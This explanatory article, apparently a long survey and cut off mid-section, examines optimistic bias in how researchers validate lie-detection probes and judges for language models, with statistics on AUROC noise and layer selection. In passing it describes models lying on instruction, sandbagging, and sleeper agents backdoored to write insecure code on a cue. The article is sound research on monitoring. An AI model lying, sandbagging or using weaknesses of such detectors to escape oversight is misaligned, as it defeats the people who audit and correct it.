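# Optimistic bias in validating lie detectors for language models

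## How lie detectors for language models are built and scored

A lie detector for a language model scores how likely a model's reply is to be a lie. Researchers use these detectors to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate their behaviour afterwards. Most detectors are either probes or judges. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on the model's internal computations. A judge is a language model that reads a transcript and rates whether the reply is deceptive. Both come in many versions, and developers tend to try several before choosing one. If they measure the chosen version's accuracy on the same data they used to choose it, the reported figure is too high on average. This excess is called optimistic bias.

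### What counts as a lie

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, which the paper takes to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that names the wrong capital because it learned the wrong one is therefore mistaken rather than lying. The definition comes from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues with 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect).

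To label a reply, researchers therefore first establish what the model believes and then compare the reply with that belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked each question five times under an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt and dropped the questions that the model got wrong. They then had the model answer as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and labelled replies that contradicted its default answer as lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, they collected one reply under a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) encouraging honesty and one under a system prompt encouraging lies.

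A single question produces several transcripts. The Liars' Bench data in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) contain about 450 statements per model with 6 to 12 transcripts each, or roughly 5,000 transcripts. Because many of these share a statement, they provide far fewer than 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers also dispute some of the labels, but the scores described below are calculated as if the labels were correct.

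### From a reply to a probe's score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise in turn. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 80. A 50-token reply from the larger model therefore yields 4,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

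The usual way to cut this down is to fix one layer and average over the tokens of the reply. If h₁, …, h_T are the activations of the T tokens at the chosen layer, the probe's input is

z = (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

Some developers use only the last token instead, or let the probe learn how much weight each token should get.

The simplest probe is the difference of means. The developer averages z over the labelled lies to get μ₁, averages it over the honest replies to get μ₀, and subtracts:

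θ = μ₁ − μ₀,  score(z) = θ · z

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose activations had only two entries, and lies averaged (3, 1) while honest replies averaged (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0), and a new reply at (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The second entry doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for lies and honest replies.

Logistic regression finds its direction by fitting. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

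p(lie | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

and chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply. The first term grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The second penalises large weights, and the developer sets its strength λ, known as the regularisation. Some such restraint is necessary, since a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, the situation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), fits its training data perfectly whether or not any real signal exists. Accuracy on the training data is worthless as evidence for that reason.

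The best-known probes of this kind come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who published them in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are trained. The training data presents the same true statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations over the statement, excluding its last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply detect whether the statement ends up true. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the settings for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which are layer 22 and λ = 10. The original tests used quite different material, in which the model played characters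 with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading, or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation ("sandbagging").

### The judge

A judge doesn't need activations, so it also works on models whose internals the developer cannot access. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning, but removed the system prompt so that the judge could not see an instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence, from 0 to 10, that the model was lying, and the researchers counted 8 or above as a lie. They chose that cutoff by rule of thumb and did not tune it.

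Text does not always show whether a model is lying, because an honest "I do not know" and a dishonest one can be the same sentence. Al Zami and colleagues report that a judge was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench but could not detect lies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

### Turning scores into a reported number

Both kinds of detector give each reply a single score. The table below lists ten hypothetical replies, four of them lies, in order of score.

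| Reply | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Label | lie | lie | honest | lie | honest | honest | lie | honest | honest | honest |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Four lies and six honest replies make 24 pairs. Lies A and B each outscore all six honest replies, D outscores five and G outscores three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1.

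AUROC depends only on the ranking. To act on the scores, a user must set a threshold above which the detector flags a reply. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four lies and wrongly flags one of the six honest replies, a false positive rate of 17%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught (75%) and the share of honest replies passed (83%), which is 79%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses a second lie and balanced accuracy falls to 75%.

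Balanced accuracy averages the share of honest dialogues and the share of deceptive dialogues that a detector classifies correctly, which matters when the classes are uneven. The roleplaying set of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, so a useless detector that flags every dialogue as deceptive is right 71% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Small sets also make every one of these numbers jumpy. If honest reply C had scored 0.65 instead of 0.80, the AUROC in the example would rise from 0.83 to 0.88 with no change to the detector. Real test sets are larger than ten replies, though often not by as much as a reader might expect:

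| Dataset | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | 84 | 203 |
| Insider trading | 80 | 91 |
| Sandbagging | 512 | 420 |
| AI Liar | 27 | 27 |
| Instructed Deception | 100 | 100 |

The first three are the sets on which the 2025 probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and the last two are among the ten that Natarajan and colleagues used. With 80 honest dialogues, one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 1.25%, so the insider-trading set cannot be used to measure a rate of 1%. Developers who want a threshold that strict often set it on ordinary chat, as Cooney and colleagues did with replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Much larger collections exist, such as the 163,016 transcripts in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), but the team assembled these to train probes, and the tests that matter most to them still use smaller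 sets of agent runs.

### Training, selection and test data

Developers use labelled training data to set the weights inside a probe, selection data (which many papers call validation data) to choose between versions of the detector, and test data to compute the final score. Test data should influence nothing else. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, stress that the use of data determines their category, whatever they are called, so data become part of development once a result from them influences another development decision.

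Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on about 3,000 samples and evaluated them on about 5,000 others. The two sets shared no trivia questions or system prompts. Few projects have that much data, which makes it tempting to use one small dataset for both tuning and evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues set aside 50 replies from each of three datasets for selection and did not reuse them for evaluation. One of the three was AI Liar, which they list at 54 replies. If both figures describe the same set, only four replies remained for the test.

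### How quickly the choices multiply

A configuration is one full set of choices for a detector. For example, a developer who wants a probe for a 32-layer model might consider a modest range of options at each step.

| Choice | Options | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 32 |
| Features: raw activations, or features that a second network extracts from them | 2 | 64 |
| Tokens: last, average or maximum | 3 | 192 |
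| Classifier: difference of means, or logistic regression at three values of λ | 4 | 768 |
| Training prompt | 10 | 7,680 |
| Threshold | 5 | 38,400 |

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a developer who compares detectors by AUROC has 7,680 candidates to choose from, about 27 for every dialogue in the roleplaying set. The options in the table are realistic. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a search over layers, four token rules and three regularisation values, and the *Censored LLMs* experiments tested ten instructions at every layer. Natarajan and colleagues could combine 57 pairs of training prompts, 12 sets of facts, five token rules and three layers into 10,260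 possible probes, and they trained 2,000 of them.

The raw count of configurations overstates the breadth of such a search, because probes from neighbouring layers often give nearly the same scores. It also omits configurations that were tried but not recorded by a script, such as a judge's prompt that a developer rewrote after looking at the results.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when a cue appears in the prompt. As a check, they also scored 1,000 random directions in activation space. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Luck only partly explains this score, because the cue left an unusually strong trace in these models' activations, and a random direction could pick up some of it. Still, a reader shown only the best direction could not have known that it was selected from 1,000.

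### Optimistic bias and distribution shift

Let D be the labelled data, ĉ the configuration that the developer chooses and Ŝ(ĉ, D) its reported score on D. Let S(ĉ) be the score that the same detector would get on average on fresh data from the same source. Then

optimistic bias = E[ Ŝ(ĉ, D) − S(ĉ) ]

where E averages over the datasets that the developer might have happened to draw. For a detector fixed before anyone looks at D, the bias is zero: the reported score may be too high or too low, but the errors cancel on average. When D itself picks ĉ, they no longer cancel, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise pushed upwards. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) defines the problem through the same comparison. According to *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*,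 the excess can be significant when analysts try numerous configurations on fewer than a few hundred samples, which describes several of the datasets above.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared two ways of choosing a layer in models of brain recordings. With the same models and test recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the best reported score by 0.034 on average. This drop only approximates the optimistic bias, because the two procedures can yield layers of different quality.

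Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a developer tests a detector and the data on which it is later used. Bajwa and Poesio trained a logistic-regression probe on facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts of the same kind, but only 0.706 on roleplaying dialogues. The score dropped because the dialogues contained a different kind of lie, not because of optimistic bias. The researchers chose the layer by cross-validation within the training data, so neither test set influenced that choice. They did report the best of five probes on the roleplaying set, but that could only have raised the 0.706. On AI Liar, whose format is closer to the training data, the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.95.

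Both problems can affect one detector, and their effects add up:

reported score − score on new lies = (reported score − score on fresh data from the same source) + (score on fresh data from the same source − score on new lies)

Suppose a developer reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a detector that then gets 0.91 on fresh transcripts from the same source and 0.72 on a new kind of lie. Selection and chance account for 0.04 of the loss, and distribution shift accounts for 0.19. An untouched test set from the same source would have revealed only the loss from selection and chance. Reducing the loss from distribution shift requires more varied lies in training, and measuring it requires test lies of the new kind. If the developer also uses those test lies to choose the configuration, the detector's score on them will be optimistically biased. For example, a probe chosen for its AUROC on roleplaying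 dialogues will have an inflated AUROC on those dialogues, however different its training data were.

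## Why the best of many scores is too high

A detector's score on a finite test set is partly luck. If S_k is the true score of candidate k (its average on fresh data) and Ŝ_k is its measured score, then

Ŝ_k = S_k + ε_k

where the noise ε_k depends on which replies happened to land in the test set. The noise averages zero for a candidate fixed in advance, but not for whichever candidate scores highest.

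Suppose three probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and score 0.66, 0.71 and 0.78. The developer keeps the third and reports 0.78, but on fresh data it would average 0.70 like the others. When the candidates are equally good, only noise separates their scores, so, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) puts it, "winning and having the largest error are the same event".

### The expected maximum

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent from one candidate to the next, the best of K equally good candidates has an optimistic bias of

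bias = σ · m_K

where m_K is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It has no simple formula for general K, but a common approximation is √(2 ln K).

| Candidates K | m_K | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The approximation is really an upper bound, and a short argument gives it. For any positive t, exp(t · max ε_k) can't exceed the sum of all K terms exp(t · ε_k), and with normal noise each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential curves upwards, exp(t · E[max]) is no larger than the average of exp(t · max). Taking logarithms gives

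E[max] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). No step requires the candidates to be independent, as Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, points out. For 16 candidates the bound is a third too high, so the exact value is the better one to use in small searches.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, and most of it comes from the first few dozen. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 doesn't quite double it, so a developer who tries 16 probes instead of 1,000 avoids less than half of the bias. For the 7,680 configurations counted earlier, m_K would be about 3.8.

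### How noisy an AUROC is

The other factor is σ. For AUROC, the usual formula comes from medical imaging, where Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, wanted to know how many scans a study needed. With a true AUROC of A, n₁ lies and n₀ honest replies, the standard error is

σ = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀) }

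Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen lies both outscore one randomly chosen honest reply, and Q₂ is the probability that one lie outscores two honest replies. Both depend on the exact distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that the distribution makes little difference to σ and suggested

Q₁ = A/(2 − A),  Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many replies. It is also smaller for very accurate detectors. At a true AUROC of 0.90, the formula gives 0.044 for AI Liar (27 lies and 27 honest replies), 0.023 for Instructed Deception (100 and 100), and 0.018 for the roleplaying set (203 and 84). The formula assumes independent replies, so these figures are usually too small where transcripts share a question or a scenario.

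A replication of the Apollo Research probes on smaller open-weight models showed this noise. The researcher trained a probe on part of the roleplaying set and scored it on the rest, and the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed used for the split. The validation set had only about 17 honest dialogues. If it had the same proportion of lies as the full set, it had about 41 lies, and at a true AUROC of 0.94 the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.030. An error of that size would produce the spread of 0.09 seen across a handful of seeds.

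The researcher then switched to five-fold cross-validation, which scores every dialogue once with a probe that didn't train on it, and got 0.9365 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That was just below 0.94, the minimum the researcher had set beforehand. Keeping only the luckiest seed would have given a score well above that minimum without any improvement in the probe.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. A developer has 25 lies and 25 honest replies and compares 16 probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.70. Then

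Q₁ = 0.70/1.30 = 0.538,  Q₂ = 0.98/1.70 = 0.576,  A² = 0.490

σ = √{ [ 0.21 + 24 × 0.0485 + 24 × 0.0865 ] / 625 } = √0.00552 = 0.074

If the 16 errors are independent, the highest score is too high by an average of 0.074 × 1.77, or about 0.13. The developer therefore reports an AUROC near 0.83 for a probe that is no better than the other 15.

Independence is too pessimistic here, because the developer scores all 16 probes on the same 50 replies. If the test set happens to contain some unusually obvious lies, every probe benefits. Suppose the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ. Each error then splits into a part that all the probes share and a part of its own:

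ε_k = σ ( √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · e_k )

Here c and the e_k are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared part c raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which probe wins, and it averages zero. Only the e_k compete, and the bias becomes

bias = σ √(1 − ρ) · m_K

With ρ = 0.85, √(1 − ρ) is 0.39 and the bias falls from 0.13 to 0.05. The second row of this table shows the same calculation with ten times as many replies.

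| Test set | Standard error | Bias, independent errors | Bias, errors correlated at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 lies, 25 honest | 0.074 | 0.131 | 0.051 |
| 250 lies, 250 honest | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

Ten times the data cuts the bias by a factor of about 3.2, and a correlation of 0.85 cuts it by a factor of 2.6. Even in the most favourable cell, the bias is as large as many of the differences developers use to rank probes.

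The normal approximation is less accurate near the top of the scale because no AUROC can exceed 1. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, estimates became more skewed towards 0.5 as the true value approached 1. A detector whose true AUROC is 0.98 can score at most 0.02 too high by luck.

### Candidates that share their luck

Measurements on language models show how much the correlation matters. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) ran one 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, which differed in sampling temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the model reasoned before answering. They scored all eight on 4,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and treated those results as the true accuracies. Then, 20,000 times, they drew a small test set from those questions,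 picked the configuration that scored best on it, and compared that score with the configuration's true accuracy.

When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the highest score was on average 3.09 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. The configuration with the highest score was on average 0.44 points less accurate than the best one, so its score exceeded its own true accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the researchers instead split the budget and gave each configuration its own eight questions, this gap was about 21 points. Having an eighth as many questions makes each score 2.8 times as noisy, which accounts for less than half of the sixfold difference. Much of the rest arises because the configurations no longer share questions, so differences in question difficulty no longer cancel out when their scores are compared.

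Scoring every candidate on the same replies is therefore the right choice for a fixed amount of data, and lie-detector developers almost always do it. Viakhirev and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the bias that holds for any shape of noise, as long as no two candidates have negatively correlated errors. For K candidates with the same standard error σ, the limit is σ(K − 1)/√K. This is 0.28 for the 16 probes above, about twice the normal-theory figure for independent errors. In their experiments with shared questions, the bias of tied candidates would typically have been about 37% of the limit.

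Their results also show that the normal formula overestimated the excess for three sets of classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate. With eight test items per candidate, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the measured excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

The same effect was an earlier concern in image classification, where researchers had used the same public test sets for years and expected this to have inflated the reported accuracies. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that the leading image models were very similar, which allows a test set to be reused more times before its scores become inflated. The similarity of probes from neighbouring layers should help in the same way, but a search that also varies the training prompt probably compares probes that are less alike.

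### Why a clear winner carries little bias

So far every candidate has had the same true score. When one is much better than the rest, it wins on almost every test set the developer might draw, including those where it scores below its true score. Its overestimates and underestimates then average out, as they would for a detector chosen in advance.

With two candidates, the bias has an exact formula. Let δ be the difference between their true scores and θ the standard deviation of the difference between their errors. With normal noise,

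bias = ( θ / √(2π) ) · exp( −δ² / 2θ² )

For two tied candidates with independent errors, θ is σ√2 and the formula gives a bias of 0.56σ, as in the first table. As the gap δ widens, the bias falls to 61% of the tied value at δ = θ, 14% at 2θ and 1% at 3θ.

Correlated errors reduce the bias here too, because θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)) shrinks as ρ rises. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) used this correlation to make comparisons between two AUROCs measured on the same patients more precise. In the example with 25 lies and 25 honest replies, θ is 0.105 for independent errors and 0.041 at a correlation of 0.85. If one probe is truly better by 0.10, the bias is 0.027 with independent errors and under 0.001 with correlated ones.

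The figures for three candidates come from decision analysis, where *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines why chosen projects tend to disappoint. An error in the original simulation made the bias fade too fast, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction more than doubled some of the values. The gap in this table is the separation between the candidates' true values, in standard deviations of the noise. The last column converts the bias to AUROC using the standard error of 0.074.

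| Gap | Chance of picking the best | Bias in units of σ | Bias in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.005 |

A larger pool usually contains a spread of qualities, with no single gap to measure. *Decision System Engineering* handles this with a quantity called reliability, λ, the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true differences. If true quality is also normally distributed, the bias is

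bias = σ √(1 − λ) · m_K

When λ = 0, the candidates are tied and the first formula applies. If the true AUROCs of the 16 probes varied as much as the noise did, λ would be 0.5, and the bias with independent errors would fall from 0.13 to 0.09. Differences in accuracy also reduce the bias for the eight MMLU-Pro configurations. If all eight had been equally accurate, with the same noise, the winning score would have been 5.15 points too high instead of 3.5.

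A developer sees only the measured scores, not δ or λ, and a large measured lead on 50 replies may be luck. The lead is informative only when compared with θ and the number of candidates. When the separation is real, though, elaborate corrections can make the estimate less accurate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared several corrections for randomised experiments and found that with a clear winner the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, because splitting or resampling the data added more variability than the correction removed.

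Bias can also arise with a single new candidate if the developer keeps it only when it appears to beat the current detector. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a change that makes things worse by an amount e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. When the change looks like an improvement, its measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average. For example, if a new probe is truly 0.03 worse than the old one and the noise has standard deviation 0.03, the probe will look about 0.016 better on average when it passes.

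### Cawley and Talbot's account

Cawley and Talbot (2010) give the standard account of this bias in machine learning in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They explain it through the variance of the selection score and measure it on ordinary benchmarks. They did not discover the bias, and they point to a similar one that Ambroise and McLachlan observed in gene-expression studies in 2002.

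Researchers at the time often defended a selection method by arguing that its estimates were unbiased. Cawley and Talbot argued that low variance matters at least as much. A score can be right on average for every configuration and still lead to a bad choice, because the developer has only one sample and picks the highest of many noisy scores.

They demonstrated this on artificial data, where they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each in steps to minimise its cross-validation error. That error, which would be the reported score, kept falling for all 100 steps. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit peculiarities of the sample.

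Adding more settings also worsened results on real data. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 input features, the researchers compared a classifier that used one scale setting for all the features with one that used a separate scale for each. The more flexible version had a better selection score, with a squared error of 37.0 against 42.6, but it misclassified 22.8% of the test cases against 16.7% for the simpler one. Setting all its scales equal would have made it identical to the simpler version, so its higher test error came entirely from how the researchers chose the settings.

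To measure the effect on reported accuracy, they compared two procedures on 13 benchmarks. In one, they tuned the classifier's two settings once on all the data and then estimated its error by ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they repeated the tuning inside every fold, a form of nested validation. The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 benchmarks. The gap was largest on two small medical datasets, breast cancer (26.3% against 27.5%) and thyroid disease (3.7% against 4.3%), and was below 0.3 percentage points on most of the others.

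Though small, those gaps were often as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms, which such papers set out to measure. They also came from tuning just two settings. Some of the gap may be a real improvement, since tuning on all the data can find slightly better settings than tuning on nine-tenths of it.

### Selection compared with other kinds of leakage

Selection on test data is one of several ways that information about the test set can leak into a result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compares them on 2,047 public tabular datasets for binary classification, with a median size of about 1,900 rows. For each type of leakage, Roth ran a correct procedure and one with a single deliberate fault on the same data and recorded the difference in AUROC.

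| Kind of leakage | Example | Average inflation of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Rescaling features using the test rows as well | below 0.005 |
| Selection | Reporting the best of 10 configurations on the test data | 0.040 |
| Selection | Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |
| Selection | Stopping training when the test score peaks | 0.008 |
| Memorisation | Copies of test rows in the training data | 0.001 to 0.073 |
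| Boundary | Splitting at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |

Reporting the best of ten configurations raised the AUROC on 92% of the datasets. Memorisation had the largest single effects, but only when there were many duplicates and the models were flexible enough to memorise them. Rescaling mattered least, although textbooks warn about it most often.

That 0.040 includes both optimistic bias and the real benefit of choosing a better configuration, because Roth's correct procedure picked one at random. To separate the two, he used random seeds, which he assumed differ only by luck. On that assumption, noise made up about 90% of the effect at around 1,900 rows, but only 8% at 100,000 rows. An inflation of 0.035 remained at the larger size because some algorithms really were better than others.

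The split is rough because estimates of seed luck differ. In one experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds inflated the score by 0.045, while in another, which used random forests (a classifier that combines many randomised decision trees), the inflation was 0.016. Screening 1, 5 or 11 algorithms gave the same inflation of 0.013 each time, which is hard to explain as selection. With only one algorithm there is nothing to choose from, so at least part of the 0.013 must have another source, although Roth attributes the result to high correlation between the algorithms' errors.

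The random-forest experiment agrees closely with the theory. The inflation was 0.012 for the best of 5 seeds, 0.016 for the best of 10 and 0.026 for the best of 100. It grew by a factor of 2.2 between 5 and 100 seeds, as did the expected maximum, which rose from 1.16 to 2.51. Logistic regression showed no inflation at any number of seeds, because it reaches the same solution whatever the seed. The seeds in the lie-detector replication mattered for a different reason: they changed the dialogues in the test set.

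Roth also repeated the experiments on samples of different sizes. The best score from ten seeds was too high by 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.105 with 100, 0.084 with 200 and 0.059 with 2,000. The square-root rule predicts that this inflation should fall sixfold between 50 and 2,000 rows, but it fell only a little over twofold. At 5,000 rows it dropped to 0.007, but Roth could run that size on fewer datasets, so the change of datasets may explain part of the drop.

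He tested no text data or language models, and he leaves open whether the effects would be the same size for them. The lie-detection sets described earlier mostly contain between 54 and 287 replies, the range in which he found some of the largest effects.

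## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the features

Developers usually choose a probe's layer with a sweep, in which they train the same kind of probe at every layer and keep the one that scores best. A sweep designed to avoid optimistic bias has six steps.

1. Run the model over all the transcripts once and store the activations at every layer.
2. Reduce each reply to one list of numbers per layer, for instance by averaging over its tokens.
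3. Divide the transcripts into training, selection and test data.
4. Train one probe per layer on the training data.
5. Score every probe on the selection data and keep the layer with the highest score.
6. Score that one probe on the test data and report the result.

Test data usually leak in at step 5. A developer who has no separate selection data scores all the probes on the test data and reports the highest score. A developer who plots test AUROC against depth and quotes the peak has also used the test data to choose a layer, even if no code made the choice. The plot is harmless if the quoted score belongs to a layer chosen on other data. Test data also leak in when a developer follows all six steps, dislikes the test score, and reruns the sweep on only the middle layers.

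### How much the peak is inflated

The most direct measurement comes from *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. These models of brain recordings are not language models, but the researchers probed them layer by layer in the same way. For each model and dataset they calculated

penalty = highest test score of any layer − test score of the layer chosen on selection data

They did this for six models, each with trained and with random weights, on three datasets, which makes 36 cases. The penalty varied widely around the average of 0.034 given earlier, and the largest was 0.191. In nine cases, the leak also reversed a conclusion. An intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's final layer when it was chosen on the test data, but scored more than 0.01 below the final layer when it was chosen on the selection data.

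Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a much smaller gap. They trained probes to read spelling, such as the last letter of a word, from the activations of 16 language models. Each of the 11 tasks had 800 examples, and the researchers tried 12 layers per model. They divided the examples into three folds and chose the layer for each fold by its accuracy on the other two. The highest accuracy over all layers exceeded the accuracy obtained this way by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The choice of layer was not fully independent of the fold left out, because the probes scored on the other two folds had trained partly on it.

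The last column of this table estimates the bias that the number of layers and the noise alone would produce if all 12 layers were equally good and their errors were independent. The estimate is rough because it also assumes typical scores for each dataset and independent test items.

| Data | Test items | Measured gap | Predicted for 12 tied layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease (AUROC) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
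| EEG, imagined movement, four classes (accuracy) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| EEG, imagined movement, two classes (AUROC) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Spelling in language models (accuracy) | 800 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.023 |

The size of the gap here depends little on the number of layers and more on noise, since the Alzheimer's set is by far the smallest and has by far the largest gap. Its 159 test recordings come from just four people, so a layer that happens to suit those four scores better on many recordings at once. This makes the real noise greater than the formula assumes.

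In the other three rows the measured gap is smaller than predicted, as expected when the layers' errors are correlated. Neither study reports how strongly they are correlated. True differences between layers probably reduce the gap further for the spelling probes, whose accuracy varied strongly with depth, so fewer layers had a realistic chance of scoring highest. On the easiest tasks their accuracy was also close to 100%, which left almost no room for luck to raise it.

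Clean selection removes the bias from a reported score, but the score can still be unstable when layers nearly tie. For one EEG model on the Alzheimer's set, several layers had almost the same selection score, and two runs of the same analysis chose different layers. Training the model appeared to improve the probe's AUROC by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in the other.

Besides mixing in real differences in layer quality, the penalty can never be negative, so it only approximates the optimistic bias.

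As a rough illustration, suppose all the layers of an 80-layer model are equally good for lie detection, with a true AUROC of 0.90 and errors correlated at 0.85. The best-scoring layer's measured AUROC would then be too high by about 0.017 on the 287 roleplaying dialogues and by about 0.04 on the 54 replies of AI Liar. Real layers differ in quality, which would lower both figures.

### The data that choose the layer

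Keeping selection data separate from test data prevents the leak but doesn't guarantee a good choice. Von Klinski and colleagues normally chose each probe's layer on a held-out part of that probe's own training set, taking the earliest layer that reached the highest AUROC. This gave a layer between 18 and 34 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 for most probes, but layer 4 for the Apollo Research probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions.

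The researchers considered layer 4 implausibly early, so they chose again using a separate set of role-play dialogues, which gave layer 22. On lies told by personas such as the flat-earther, the probe's AUROC was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22. Neither choice used test data, so the difference of 0.217, which is several times the average EEG penalty, is not due to optimistic bias.

The rule probably selects an early layer because a probe can tell honest from dishonest instructions at many depths, so many layers get near-perfect validation scores and the tie-break decides. Bajwa and Poesio saw this in their sweep of a smaller Llama model, where every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996. Their rule selected layer 12, the first to reach 1.000. Validation data of this kind can rule out bad layers but give almost no indication of which remaining ones will work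 on a different kind of lie.

Choosing the layer with the role-play set did not always help. Part of the probe's success on persona lies came from the system prompts, which differed between honest and false replies. When von Klinski and colleagues used the same persona prompt for both, the AUROC was 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer 22, so layer 22 was no longer better. For another Apollo probe, using the role-play set changed the chosen layer from 5 to 36 and lowered the AUROC on persona lies from 0.470 to 0.196.

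### Selection rules in current papers

A selection set can also contain too little information even when it is properly separate. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied unsafe tool calls rather than lies. A tool call is a model's request to run an outside program. The study used 35 scenarios to train its probes, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength of an intervention and 40 for the final test, and kept related scenarios in the same set.

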